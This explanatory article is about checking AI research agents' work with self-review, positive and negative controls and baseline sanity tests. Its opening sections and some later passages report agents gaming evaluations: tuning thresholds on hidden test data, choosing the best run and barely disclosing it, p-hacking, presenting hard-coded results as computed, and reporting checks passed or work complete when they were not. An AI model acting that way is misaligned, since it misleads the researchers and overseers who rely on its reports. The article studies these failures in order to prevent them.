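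In a shadow evaluation, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished conference papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. As Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise it, the agents handled the engineering competently but made little scientific progress, and the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. This is also evidence that poor programming is not the main obstacle, though two projects are too few to show whether the agents lacked knowledge, judgement or persistence.

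### Did they read their own records?

Agents often check a summary of their work instead of the work itself, as Trehan and Chopra's evaluation agents did. According to Fei and colleagues, evidence of most of the failures they found was already in the agent's own folder, but the agent never compared it with the report.

In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two sizes, but its launch program included them at only one, so four planned runs never started. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but took the list of experiments from the launch program instead of the original plan. The checker therefore reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent kept trusting it in later reviews.

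The Opus 4.8 agent that worked on molecular energies relied on similarly shallow checks. It searched its paper for placeholder text and formatting errors, found none and reported that every check had passed. When the same agent, with the same knowledge, later read the finished paper from beginning to end, it found nine substantial errors that the searches had missed. *SciWorkBench* describes similar self-checks, which often test whether the code runs and the files exist but not whether the result fits the evidence.

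The misattributed numbers also suggest poor record-keeping more than invention, since invented numbers would usually be missing from the agents' files. But poor reading can't explain the load-forecasting paper or the chemistry study with the automatic zero, because in both the agent had found the fault and described it accurately.

### Did anything make them act on what they found?

For those cases, Fei and colleagues offer a more direct explanation, which is that a self-review is only more text from the same model, and nothing in the system requires the paper to change because of it. They argue that when a report's own author calls it uninterpretable, the system could refuse it until either the result or the claim changes. They did not test this.

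The agents' instructions fit this explanation well. Each agent wrote its paper and then added a review to the end, so the same file could contain an honest review and an unchanged abstract. A human author usually has to answer a damning review before publication, but here the same model was author, reviewer and editor, and the editor had no instruction to reject anything.

*Into the Unknown* shows that a chance to revise is not enough to prevent these failures. After each session, the system restarted the agent and asked it to assess its work, for up to five rounds. Agents made real repairs in these rounds, but they could stop as soon as they considered the submission complete. Every agent had also been told in advance that its numbers had to match its logs, and this did not prevent the failures either.

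*Fail Loudly* provides some evidence that checks outside the model help. RADAR, which separates interpreting a question from checking the running analysis, made 29% fewer silent errors than DS-STAR. The two systems also explored the data differently, so the whole reduction can't be attributed to the checks. RADAR still made 289 silent errors, which is consistent with many faults passing the available checks or going unnoticed by the agent. Similarly, a gate that acts on an agent's self-review can stop a paper if the agent has admitted that the baseline is broken, but not if the agent mistakes the broken baseline for a discovery.

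### Did training teach them to report success?

Developers train agents partly by rewarding completed tasks. If the reward depends on whether the output looks successful, training could favour agents that report a confident result and leave its problems for a later section. For example, the chemistry study received full marks although its control could only give zero, and training on such scores would have rewarded the agent for reporting the comparison. Fei and colleagues used the scores to evaluate agents, not to train them, so this example is not evidence that training caused the behaviour.

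Some agents do sacrifice a fair test for a good score. One GLM-5.2 run in AutoResearchEval called the scoring service 128 times and kept the thresholds that did best on the hidden test data. In InnovationEval, a 2026 case study that Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise, agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The transcripts showed that the agents understood what they were doing, but they disclosed it only in passing or not at all. Without the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

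The agents' behaviour is too inconsistent to suggest a general wish to deceive. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) studied p-hacking, which means trying different analyses and reporting the one with the most favourable p-value. Advanced agents refused in one setting and did it in up to 100% of their analyses in another. Outright faking was rare in *Into the Unknown*, where two of the 135 submissions presented hard-coded results as computed ones. An agent trained to succeed by any means would presumably not write a review that refutes its own main result.

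A milder bias is harder to dismiss. The agent may put a favourable comparison in the abstract and its doubts in the limitations because successful papers are usually written that way, or because training rewarded it for finishing. Checking whether the misattributed numbers mostly favour the new method could help test for a bias towards success, since careless copying should hurt the method about as often as it helps.

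The differences between successive models suggest that training matters. Fei and colleagues saw similar rates of unsupported claims in all eight of their systems and predicted that stronger models were unlikely to remove them, because agents could already compare a report with its files. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence in 14 of 15 submissions, while Opus 5.5, on the same problems and in the same harness, did so in five. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in three and GPT-6 Astra in none. None of the agents had a gate, so its absence can't explain these differences. The newer models were more likely to check their numbers or to report them correctly, but it is unclear from this comparison whether the cause was greater ability, different rewards or both.

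## How do positive and negative controls expose a broken comparison?

Even when every number in an agent's paper matches its logs, the comparison can be worthless, because a broken baseline's score is in the logs too. Positive and negative controls test the experiment by running it on cases with known answers. These runs are in addition to the control condition, which is the baseline the new method has to beat. Much of the reasoning behind positive and negative controls comes from drug trials and epidemiology.

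### Why a drug trial may need a drug that already works

Suppose a new antidepressant does no better than a placebo in a trial. Either the drug is useless or the trial could not have detected a useful one, perhaps because many patients skipped their doses. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. It lists depression among several conditions for which effective standard drugs don't reliably beat a placebo, even in well-controlled trials.

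One solution is a third arm that receives an established drug as a positive control. If that drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect a working treatment, so the new drug's failure is evidence against the new drug. If the established drug fails too, the trial provides no evidence about the new one.

Similarly, if a trial has no placebo arm and a new drug does as well as an established one, either both drugs worked or neither did, and the result doesn't show which. The Dreamer experiment had the same flaw because the agents announced success when their method matched a baseline that had never received a reward.

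According to the FDA, a win is easier to interpret because a difference between two treatments itself shows that the trial could detect one. This reasoning works if the control is an inert pill, which can hardly do worse than no treatment. But a machine-learning baseline can score far below its proper level, so a win over it may only reflect the baseline's failure. The guidance describes a similar problem in tests of skin preparations, where the drug-free preparation used as a placebo may itself be harmful. An extra untreated arm then lets researchers measure the total effect of the drug and the preparation together. The persistence forecast that the load-forecasting agent left out would have served much the same purpose as the untreated arm.

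### Testing for effects that cannot exist

Epidemiologists usually can't assign treatments at random, so they worry more about finding effects that aren't there. Suppose people who take a vitamin supplement have fewer heart attacks. The supplement may protect the heart, or the people who take it may be more careful about their health. Epidemiologists can check whether supplement takers also have fewer traffic injuries, which no vitamin can prevent. If they do, caution or something like it probably explains at least part of the difference in heart attacks.

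Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, credit Lipsitch and colleagues with popularising the term "negative control" in epidemiology. Lipsitch and colleagues set two conditions, which for this example amount to the following:

1. The supplement must not affect traffic injuries, directly or indirectly.
2. The biases that could distort the comparison of heart attacks must also affect the comparison of injuries.

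The second condition is easier to overlook. Lightning strikes would meet the first, but health-conscious people are probably struck about as often as anyone else, so comparing strike rates would show no difference whether or not the heart-attack result was biased.

Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will count as a null result, because a researcher who has already seen the result can explain away a failed control. They also describe an approach by Schuemie and colleagues that uses many negative controls, 37 in one of its original applications and 67 in the other. The estimates for these controls show how far off the method tends to be when the true effect is zero, and researchers can compare the main result with that spread instead of a theoretical one.

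Researchers can turn a negative control into a positive one by adding cases to the data. If a treatment has no effect on an outcome, the true ratio of risks between treated and untreated people is 1. Doubling the number of cases among the treated raises the true ratio to 2, so a sound analysis should report about 2. This assumes that the added cases have the same measurement errors as the real ones. OHDSI's *Chapter 18 Method Validity*, part of a handbook on health-data research, calls all such questions with known answers "control hypotheses".

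### The four possible outcomes

With one control of each kind, there are four possible results:

| Positive control | Negative control | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The experiment can detect an effect of the tested size and does not create one from nothing. Within the reach of the two controls, both a gain and a null result are informative. |
| Passes | Fails | Something other than the method separates the arms, so a gain is not evidence for the method. |
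| Fails | Passes | The experiment misses an effect it should find. A null result is no evidence against the method, and a gain may come from a defective baseline. |
| Fails | Fails | Neither a gain nor a null result means anything until someone finds the fault. |

The load-forecasting experiment would probably have matched the third row. Comparing the broken LSTM with a second copy of itself would have correctly shown no difference. But the LSTM could not learn, so it would have failed a test on a simulated building with a simple daily cycle, which a working network learns easily.

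### Five controls for machine learning

Researchers can adapt these ideas to machine learning in at least five ways, each with its own blind spot:

| Control | Expected result | Faults it can expose | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline against itself, with different seeds | No difference | Arms that differ in data, tuning, hardware or scoring | A baseline that is equally broken in both arms |
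| Shuffled labels | Chance-level score | Leakage and some scoring errors | A model that never learns |
| Planted effect of known size | That effect | Insensitive or incorrect scoring | Anything that goes wrong before the planting |
| Removal of a component known to matter | A clear drop | A switch that does nothing | Faults unrelated to that component |
| Check that the treatment was applied | Treatment in one arm only | A contaminated control or an untreated method | A treatment that runs but works badly |

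**Identical arms.** The experimenter runs the baseline in both arms, so any difference beyond chance comes from the experimental setup. The run has to include everything done to each arm in the real experiment. In the earlier example, the "method" got 20 learning rates and the baseline got one, and the "method" won by about 0.037 even though both were the same algorithm. An identical-arms run would expose this advantage if it repeated the tuning, but not if it started from the tuned settings.

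If the experimenter shuffles all the labels before splitting the data, the inputs no longer predict the labels. With two equally common classes and 1,000 independent test examples, the model's accuracy should be between 46.9% and 53.1% in about 95% of runs. A much higher score means that information about the test answers is reaching the model.

When labels are shuffled affects whether the control can detect a leak. In the SetScope project, the same concert recordings appeared in both training and test pairs. Shuffling the "same song" labels among the finished pairs would have missed this leak, because each pair's label would have been arbitrary and recognising a recording would not have helped predict it. A better control gives the recordings random song titles before pairing them. A classifier could then learn from the training pairs which recordings share a made-up title and score well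 on the test pairs, which would expose the leak. Only this second control shares the main comparison's bias, as a negative control must.

One positive control is to plant an effect of known size. Suppose a baseline answers 60% of questions correctly. The experimenter copies its answers into a second arm and replaces a random tenth of them with the correct answers. About 40% of the replaced answers were wrong, so the second arm's accuracy should rise by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. A reported gain of zero, or of 0.10, would point to a fault in the scoring or the comparison. This check takes seconds, but it can't show whether the baseline learned anything, because the effect is planted after training. To test the training too, the experimenter has to put a known pattern in the training data, as with the simulated building, though there are more direct ways to check whether a single model has trained.

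Removing either of two techniques from Melis and colleagues' retuned LSTM made its predictions clearly worse. If a team repeats this with its own copy and sees no change, the setting that should remove the technique probably isn't working, like the memory setting that never reached the model.

In a **treatment check**, the experimenter searches the run records for the treatment itself, such as tool calls or the number of attacks delivered. This is how Wu found that all six control agents were using the tools they were supposed to do without. Drug trials have the same problem, and the FDA guidance lists poor compliance and the use of other medication among the factors that reduce a trial's assay sensitivity.

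### How far apart identical arms can be

Identical arms rarely score exactly the same, so the experimenter needs a limit. Suppose each arm has five seeds and scores vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.01. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

0.01 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 0.0063

If the standard deviation is known from many earlier runs, the averages should differ by less than 1.96 × 0.0063 = 0.012 in 95% of trials. Usually the experimenter has to estimate it from the same ten runs, which raises the multiplier to 2.31, the value for eight degrees of freedom. With an estimate of 0.01, the limit is then about 0.015.

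A difference within the limit doesn't prove that the arms are equal. With the limit at 0.012, a fault that lowers one arm by 0.02 would trigger the alarm in about 88% of trials, but a fault of 0.01 in only about 35%. An experimenter hoping to report a gain of 0.01 therefore needs more seeds for this control as well as for the main comparison. Four times as many seeds would halve the limit.

These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the experimenter does the test only once. An agent that repeats a failed identical-arms run until it passes will eventually get a pass by chance.

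### How much a pass or a failure changes the odds

The value of a positive control depends on how often it passes in a working set-up and how often in a broken one. Suppose 20% of controls are broken, and that the test passes in 95% of working set-ups and 10% of broken ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a fault after each result:

after a pass: (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.78 = 2.6%

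after a failure: (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22 = 82%

Of 1,000 experiments, 780 would pass, including 20 with a broken control, and 220 would fail, including 40 false alarms. A failure is therefore a good reason to look for a fault but not proof of one.

The 20% rate of broken controls is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the rate for agents. If half of all controls were broken, a pass would leave a 9.5% chance of a fault. The result also depends on the assumption that only 10% of broken set-ups pass the test. If 60% of them passed, a pass would lower the chance of a fault only from 20% to about 14%, and a test that every set-up passes would leave it at 20%.

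### An agent that analyses shuffled data

Controls can also test the agent itself. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, a dataset and a yes-or-no question. The agent analysed the data and answered with a number from 0 (a strong "No") to 100 (a strong "Yes"). They instructed it to take statistical significance into account.

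The negative control was the same dataset with each column shuffled independently:

```
for column in data.columns:
    data[column] = shuffle(data[column])
```

Every column keeps its values, so averages and ranges stay the same, but each row now combines one person's age with another person's income and a third person's answer. Any relationship the agent reports must come from chance or from the agent.

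The researchers also made five changes that should not alter a competent analyst's conclusion, and applied them to both the real and the shuffled data:

- They added irrelevant columns.
- They replaced the column names with generic ones such as "feature1".
- They swapped the column names around but left the descriptions in the accompanying file unchanged.
- They prefaced the question with a strong belief that the answer is "Yes".
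- They did the same with "No".

The third change is the least clearly harmless, since an analyst who trusts the swapped names would study the wrong column. But which of the five changes was used accounted for less than 6% of the variation in the agent's answers on any dataset. With 20 runs per change, each question had 100 answers from real data and 100 from shuffled data.

Two tests summarise these answers. The first, the Yes check, determines whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The researchers drew 10,000 random samples of 100 from the 100 answers, with replacement, and calculated the average of each. The p-value is approximately the share of these averages at or below 50, and the check passes if the p-value is under 0.05.

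The second is the Overlap check, which compares the distributions of answers on real and shuffled data:

OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

Here f_real(x) and f_shuffled(x) are smoothed curves, each with an area of 1, that show how often the agent gave each answer x. At every point, the formula takes the lower curve, so OVL is the area the two curves share. It is 0 if the answers never coincide and 1 if the distributions are identical. The check passes if OVL is below 0.2.

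| Yes check | Overlap check | Interpretation by Rewolinski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The "Yes" is stable |
| Passes | Fails | The "Yes" may not come from the data |
| Fails | Passes | There is some signal, but not enough for a "Yes" |
| Fails | Fails | There is no evidence for a "Yes" |

### Results on eleven questions

The questions came from BLADE, a collection of published datasets for testing data-analysis agents:

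| Question | Average answer, shuffled data | Average answer, real data | OVL | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an instructor's beauty affect student ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth during life than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.019 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.069 | Both |
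| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect who wins monkey contests? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.540 | Neither |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic readers? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.681 | Neither |
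| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | Neither |
| Does children's social learning vary by culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | Neither |

For six of the eleven questions, a "Yes" was not well supported. But for every question, the agent answered "Yes" in at least some runs, so a user who ran it once could have received a "Yes" to any of them.

The school question, which uses a dataset called caschools, is the most instructive case. Its average answer on real data was slightly higher than the mortgage question's, and both averages were significantly above 50, so someone who looked only at the Yes check would have trusted the school result at least as much as the mortgage result. But the school answers were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 19.9, and many were low enough to overlap with the answers on shuffled data.

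Rewolinski and colleagues take this to mean that the school conclusion may not be grounded in the data, which seems too strong. On shuffled data the agent averaged only 17.3, so it rarely mistook noise for an effect. Most of the overlap must come from runs in which it analysed the real data and answered "No". The real data clearly changed its answers, but the conclusion also depended on how each run did the analysis. In a separate test that followed the steps of an analysis, the agent's choice of main variable was the most stable, followed by its choice of other variables to adjust for, and then its final conclusion.

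The classification also depends on the cut-off of 0.2. The school question would have passed both checks with a cut-off of 0.3, and the mortgage question would have failed one with a cut-off of 0.1. These two questions also needed the most runs. For eight of the eleven datasets, five to ten runs gave the same classification as the full set at least 95% of the time. For the school question, fewer than half of the smaller samples agreed with the full result until the samples reached about 50 runs, and the mortgage question needed about 100. Two or three runs can mislead, because if all of them happen to exceed 50, the Yes check returns a p-value of about 0.0001 whatever the true average.

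### Why the agent found effects in noise

The agent sometimes gave a strong "Yes" on shuffled data, usually because it misunderstood statistical significance or because it tried several models and relied on the most favourable one. It made the first mistake on the shuffled data about extramarital affairs, where it found that 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of those with children had had an affair. Its two p-values, 0.78 and 0.87, gave almost no evidence of a link, but it answered 80 and wrote that the data supported one.

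The shuffled data on social learning provide an example of the second. Age was unrelated to both outcomes, and location was unrelated to the first outcome. But several of the eight locations differed significantly on the second outcome, so the agent answered 70.

To test whether the agent could recognise such results as fragile, the researchers had the same model review each finished analysis, including its code. The reviewer estimated how many of 100 slightly different but reasonable repeats would give a higher answer. The researchers compared this estimate with the share of the other runs that did, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.34 on real data but only 0.18 on shuffled data, where a warning would have been most valuable. The estimates mostly fell between 30 and 70, though the actual shares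 must range from nearly 100% for the lowest answer to 0% for the highest.

Human analysts disagree too. Twenty-nine human teams had earlier analyzed the red-card question, and three data scientists scored their reports on the same scale. They scored 76% of the reports as a "Yes", compared with 86% of the agent's runs, and the human scores were more evenly spread. The model in this study is also several generations old, and newer ones may misread p-values less often.

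### A "No" needs a positive control

Five of the questions failed both checks, which Rewolinski and colleagues describe as the least ambiguous outcome. But an agent may answer "No" because there is no effect or because it missed one. For example, the published study behind the monkey question reported that location outweighed group size, and the two checks can't show whether the agent corrected that study or missed a real effect.

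A planted signal can help. The researchers fitted a linear regression to each dataset and used its predictions as a new outcome, with enough random noise added that the signal explained a chosen share p of the variation:

noise variance = signal variance × (1 − p) / p

At p = 0.01, the noise has 99 times the variance of the signal. With no signal, every dataset failed both checks, as it should. As the signal grew to 1% and then 10%, the agent's answers generally rose and the overlap fell. The answers fell for two datasets, which is also correct, because the question asked about an effect in one direction and the signal was in the opposite direction. The checks therefore respond to real effects, though not uniformly.

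The same idea helps with an experiment by Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*. They gave two agents the same American health survey and told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded with defensible methods. For every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, the first agent found a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower), and the second found a score 0.005 points higher (interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher).

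The second agent's interval contains the first agent's estimate, so these conclusions are compatible, although Fa and Culjak present them as conflicting. The second analysis was less precise. Judging by the width of its interval, it would have detected a planted effect of 0.045 only about a third of the time. A positive control would have shown that its "no link" result was close to uninformative. Fa and Culjak propose that every result from an agent should come with the agent's best attempt at refuting it. That is reasonable, but a test counts as an attempted refutation only if it is sensitive enough.

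### Analysis scripts tested before they see the results

A research team can also test its agents' code before using it. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a small program that had learned to play the video game Doom by imitating a scripted expert. They wanted to know whether the program played worse in real time because its decisions came late or because they were bad. For their control, they made the expert wait for the program's server before every move, so that the expert made its usual decisions but as slowly as the program.

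AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI helped design the experiments, wrote the experiment and analysis scripts, and ran them. The team tested every analysis script on positive and negative controls before running it on the real results. A script that subtracts the arms in the wrong order, for example, would report a loss on a positive control with a planted gain. This error is harder to recognise in real results, because nobody knows the right answer and people give little scrutiny to a number they like. The team also fixed each experiment's plan in advance and used an automated gate to compare every reported number with the logged data.

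The paper doesn't say how many scripts failed their controls, so it can't show how many faults the controls prevented. It does report two errors caught by its checks as a whole. One was a statistic that included decisions made after the player had run out of ammunition. The other was a manuscript that an agent had cut from 7,545 to about 1,100 words while reporting that the work was complete.

The same project used several of the controls described above. Before training anything, the team tested its main measure, the share of shots that hit, on scripts known to differ. The expert script hit 99.7% of its shots, a version that fired too readily hit 31.9%, and one with a 0.1-second delay hit 43.1%. A version that never stepped sideways hit 99.8%, so the measure did not detect every change in behavior.

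An identical-arms control revealed a problem when the team tried to save time by running three games at once. The same delayed expert played in all three, and its accuracy should have been between 86.2% and 89.2%, its range in five earlier runs on its own. It was between 53.2% and 58.3%, because the overloaded computer skipped most of the moments when the expert could have acted. If the control had run alone and the method in parallel, the overload alone would have made the method look about 30 percentage points worse. The team then ran its Doom evaluations one at a time.

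Shin and colleagues also checked that the treatment was applied. In one study, they imposed the same pattern of delays on the expert and the learned program and confirmed that the actual delay matched the intended one in 99.9% of decisions. With delays equal, the program's accuracy was still 5.8 points lower than the expert's (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.5), so they could attribute the gap to worse decisions. An earlier study had only compared how often each arm missed its chance to act, and two of its five pairs of runs fell outside the permitted range.

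Their results also show why independent runs matter for the limit on identical arms. Running the expert with 200 different seeds produced only 103 different games, because 98 of the seeds led to the same one. Five seeds picked at random from the 200 would give about 3.5 different games on average. The team counted distinct games instead of seeds, because treating copies as independent evidence would have overstated its certainty.

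### What can pass both controls and still be broken

A control detects only faults in the parts of the experiment it uses. In the methane study, simulations of other materials could all have given correct results while the winning database entry still lacked its negative ions. Suppose the positive control from the earlier calculation uses the parts where 60% of faults occur and catches 90% of those faults. It then passes in 46% of broken set-ups instead of 10%, and the chance of a fault after a pass is 11% instead of 2.6%.

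Column shuffling has this kind of blind spot because it breaks the link between the treatment and the outcome along with their links to any third factor that influences both. If an agent mistakes such a factor's influence for an effect of the treatment, it will consistently answer "Yes" on the real data and "No" on the shuffled data, and so pass both checks. The question about instructors' beauty had the cleanest result of the eleven, but this doesn't show that beauty causes better ratings. Shuffling every column fails Lipsitch and colleagues' second condition, because the shuffled data no longer contain the bias. Rewolinski and colleagues acknowledge that a conclusion can be stable and still biased, and suggest developing methods that remove the signal but preserve more of the data's structure.

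Two opposing biases can also cancel out, producing a null result that hides both, according to *Negative controls*, a paper on the limits of the method in epidemiology. Conversely, a negative control may fail because of a problem that doesn't affect the main comparison, such as errors in measuring the control outcome.

The hardest faults to catch are those that the test shares with the experiment. Shin and colleagues built a program to replay recorded real-time games with exactly the same delays. Its self-test compared it with an older program for simulating delays. But both programs handled pending decisions in the same way, so their agreement could not show whether the replay matched the real game. The replay did not match, because the game engine updated its clock only when it received an action. The recordings therefore showed each decision taking effect at the moment the player had observed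 the game, and the replay let players act on fresher information than they had in the real game.

To test the replay, the team had each player repeat its own games under its own recorded delays, which should have reproduced the recordings. None of the 150 games matched. The three players had hit between 80.9% and 87.8% of their shots in the recordings, but all hit about 99% in the replay. In 124 of the games, the replay even counted more kills than shots. With every player hitting nearly every shot, an improved version of the learned program appeared no better than the original, although the real-time games had shown a gain. The team had decided in advance to reject the replay if fewer than 90% of games matched, so it rejected the replay.

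Adding more controls helps only if they can fail for different reasons. In the earlier calculation, if a second, independent positive control with the same error rates also passed, the chance of a fault would fall from 2.6% to about 0.3%. If both controls pass because they use the same faulty scoring function, the chance stays at 2.6%.

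## How can one tell whether a baseline model was trained properly?

Positive and negative controls test a whole comparison, but researchers can also test the baseline alone before comparing it with any method. The quickest of these tests take seconds. It makes sense to run them from quickest to slowest and stop at the first failure, since a final score means little if the weights never changed during training.

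| Step | Cost | Expected result | Faults it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look at the first loss | One pass over one batch | About ln K for K classes | Wrong loss function, wrong output layer, damaged weights |
| 2. Compare weights before and after a step | One training step | Every trainable part changes | Frozen or disconnected layers, wrong optimizer settings, lost updates |
| 3. Fit a single batch | Up to a few hundred steps | Loss falls close to zero | Learning rate far too low, broken gradients |
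| 4. Beat a trivial predictor | One training run | Clearly better than a constant guess or the last value | Mismatched labels, useless inputs, failed training |
| 5. Reach the reference score | Several full runs | Within a tolerance set in advance | Most faults that lower the score noticeably |
| 6. Tune both arms equally | Dozens to thousands of runs | No easy improvement left | An undertuned baseline |

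### The first loss

An untrained classifier should give each of K classes a probability of about 1/K. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the average of −ln(probability given to the right class), so it should start near

−ln(1/K) = ln K

A classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.303. If the first loss on a batch of 32 is 73.7, the program is probably adding up the examples' losses instead of averaging them, because 32 × 2.303 ≈ 73.7.

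If the ten classes are equally common, 2.303 is also the lowest loss that a constant guess can get, so a model that still scores 2.303 after training has learned nothing useful. With unequal classes, a constant guess does better. For two classes that make up 90% and 10% of the data, always predicting those shares gives a loss of 0.325, well below ln 2 = 0.693. A trained model with a loss of 0.4 has improved on its starting point but is still worse than this guess.

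Some healthy models fail the test. *torchtest2* reports that common implementations of two image classifiers, EfficientNet and MNASNet, start at two to six times ln K because their default weights make them overconfident. A high first loss is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of a fault. The right comparison for an already trained model is the loss of a correctly loaded copy, which was 1.48 in the case of the damaged gpt-oss-20b.

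### One step, then one batch

The second step needs only a copy of the weights:

```
before = {name: p.detach().clone()
          for name, p in model.named_parameters()}
train_one_step(model, batch)
for name, p in model.named_parameters():
    print(name, (p != before[name]).float().mean())
```

The program prints the share of weights that changed in each part of the model. A share of zero can mean that the layer is frozen or disconnected, or that the programmer created the optimizer before replacing the layer. Printing the share is better than checking only whether each weight matrix changed. That check would probably have passed in the bfloat16 fault described earlier, because 8% of the sampled weights changed.

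A low share can be harmless, because a word's embedding usually gets no gradient if the word is absent from the batch. Some designs also start certain layers at zero, which leaves the layers behind them without a gradient on the first step. *torchtest2* therefore only warns if a parameter didn't change because its gradient was zero, but reports a failure if the parameter didn't change despite a nonzero gradient.

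Wen and colleagues use a similar trick to check that a checkpoint loaded fully. They fill every parameter with NaN, the code for an undefined number, before loading it. Any weight the load skips stays NaN, whereas a leftover random weight would look normal.

In the third step, the model trains repeatedly on one small batch, which a network of reasonable size should be able to memorise. The default target in *torchtest2* is a tenth of the initial loss within 200 steps. For ten classes, the loss would fall from 2.30 to 0.23. The model then typically assigns the right answer a probability of about 79%.

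Practitioners often recommend checking that a model can fit a single batch, but this test misses many faults. *torchtest2* compared several checks on models with deliberately planted bugs. Fitting one batch caught 96% of the cases with a learning rate of zero and all those with undefined gradients. It caught only 2% of the cases in which the optimizer was missing the last layer, and none in which the model ignored its attention mask, which marks the padding that a language model should disregard. The rest of the network can memorise a few examples without the faulty part. The comparison counted any 10% fall in the loss as a pass, so a stricter target might catch more. No target would expose shuffled labels, because a network can memorise wrong labels too.

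### Beating a guess

The fourth step should detect shuffled labels, because a model trained on them can't predict correct test labels better than chance. The trivial predictor should be the best one available. For a classifier, it usually predicts the most common class, and for a forecast, it may predict the mean or the last value.

For a series with a stable mean and variance, the expected squared error of repeating the last value is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance, where ρ is the correlation between successive values. This gives

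R² = 1 − 2(1 − ρ) = 2ρ − 1

When the correlation ρ between consecutive readings is 0.5, using the last value as the forecast is no better than using the mean, but at ρ = 0.95 it has an R² of 0.90. The broken LSTM in the load-forecasting experiment beat the mean, with an R² of 0.076. For forecasts one step ahead, it would have been less accurate than repeating the last value at any correlation above 0.54. Energy use in a building rarely jumps from one reading to the next, so the LSTM would very probably have failed this comparison.

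### How close to the reference is close enough?

A baseline can pass all these checks and still score far lower than it should. The fifth step is to compare its score with a reference score, using a tolerance wide enough to cover chance variation in both and known differences in data, hardware and testing.

Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 76.0%, averaged over three runs. A researcher retrains the model with five seeds and finds a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The paper's released checkpoint scores 0.3 points lower in the researcher's test setup than in the original, so the fair reference is 75.7%. In earlier runs on both types of graphics processor, the hardware changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

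If the paper's runs varied as much as the new ones, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

0.4 × √(1/5 + 1/3) = 0.29

With a standard deviation estimated from only five runs, the 95% multiplier is 2.78, so chance accounts for up to 0.81 points. Adding 0.2 for hardware gives a tolerance of about 1.0, so the baseline should average between 74.7% and 76.7%. A lower average suggests a fault in training, and a higher one may come from leakage.

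If the new method appears to gain 0.8 points, a baseline within the tolerance could still have a defect large enough to explain the whole gain. Running twenty seeds lowers the tolerance to about 0.7, but no number of new seeds can bring it below 0.65, because the published average comes from only three runs. If the paper had reported the best of its three runs instead, the reference would be about 0.34 points too high on average.

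Researchers should measure the noise in their own setup instead of relying on a figure from another study. Wen and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Pham and colleagues that identical training runs with the same seed differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 points. In their own work, repeated runs of GLM-5.3-Flash differed in loss by at most 0.02%, but when the model resumed from a checkpoint, its loss was off by up to 3.7% because the optimizer's step count had been lost. A tolerance of 5% would have hidden this fault.

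They also apply measured noise to single training steps. Their check compares the gradients, which determine how the weights change, with those from a trusted implementation:

error = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

Here g and g_ref are the two sets of gradients, and the bars denote the length of a vector. The limit is four times the larger of two noise measurements: the difference between repeated runs and the difference between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. In the runs examined, steps without a known defect reached at most 3.44 times the noise, while defective steps that failed the check were at 4.35 times or more. The limit of four separates these groups by a small margin, so it may need adjusting for other models.

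### Agents that measured the noise themselves

Some research agents measure noise without being told to. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* described 153 runs by agents based on 18 models. Each agent had to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. The agents each had eight GPUs, no internet access and, in the longest runs, more than a week.

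The instructions gave a slightly high estimate of the variation in loss between seeds. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured this variation instead of relying on the estimate. In 42, it also discovered that the loss varies even between runs of the same recipe with the same seed, which the instructions had deliberately left out. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can detect smaller differences between two recipes by giving them the same seed.

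The runs in which agents measured the noise were concentrated at the top of the results table. That doesn't show that measuring it caused their success, because stronger models may be better at everything, including measuring noise. But overestimating the noise makes the tolerance too wide, which lets defective baselines pass and makes real improvements look like chance.

To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe on eight fixed seeds and reach an average loss below 3.27859. According to Prime Intellect, the margin of 0.00141 leaves about one chance in a thousand of passing by luck. If the losses are normally distributed, that implies the loss of single runs has a standard deviation of roughly 0.0013.

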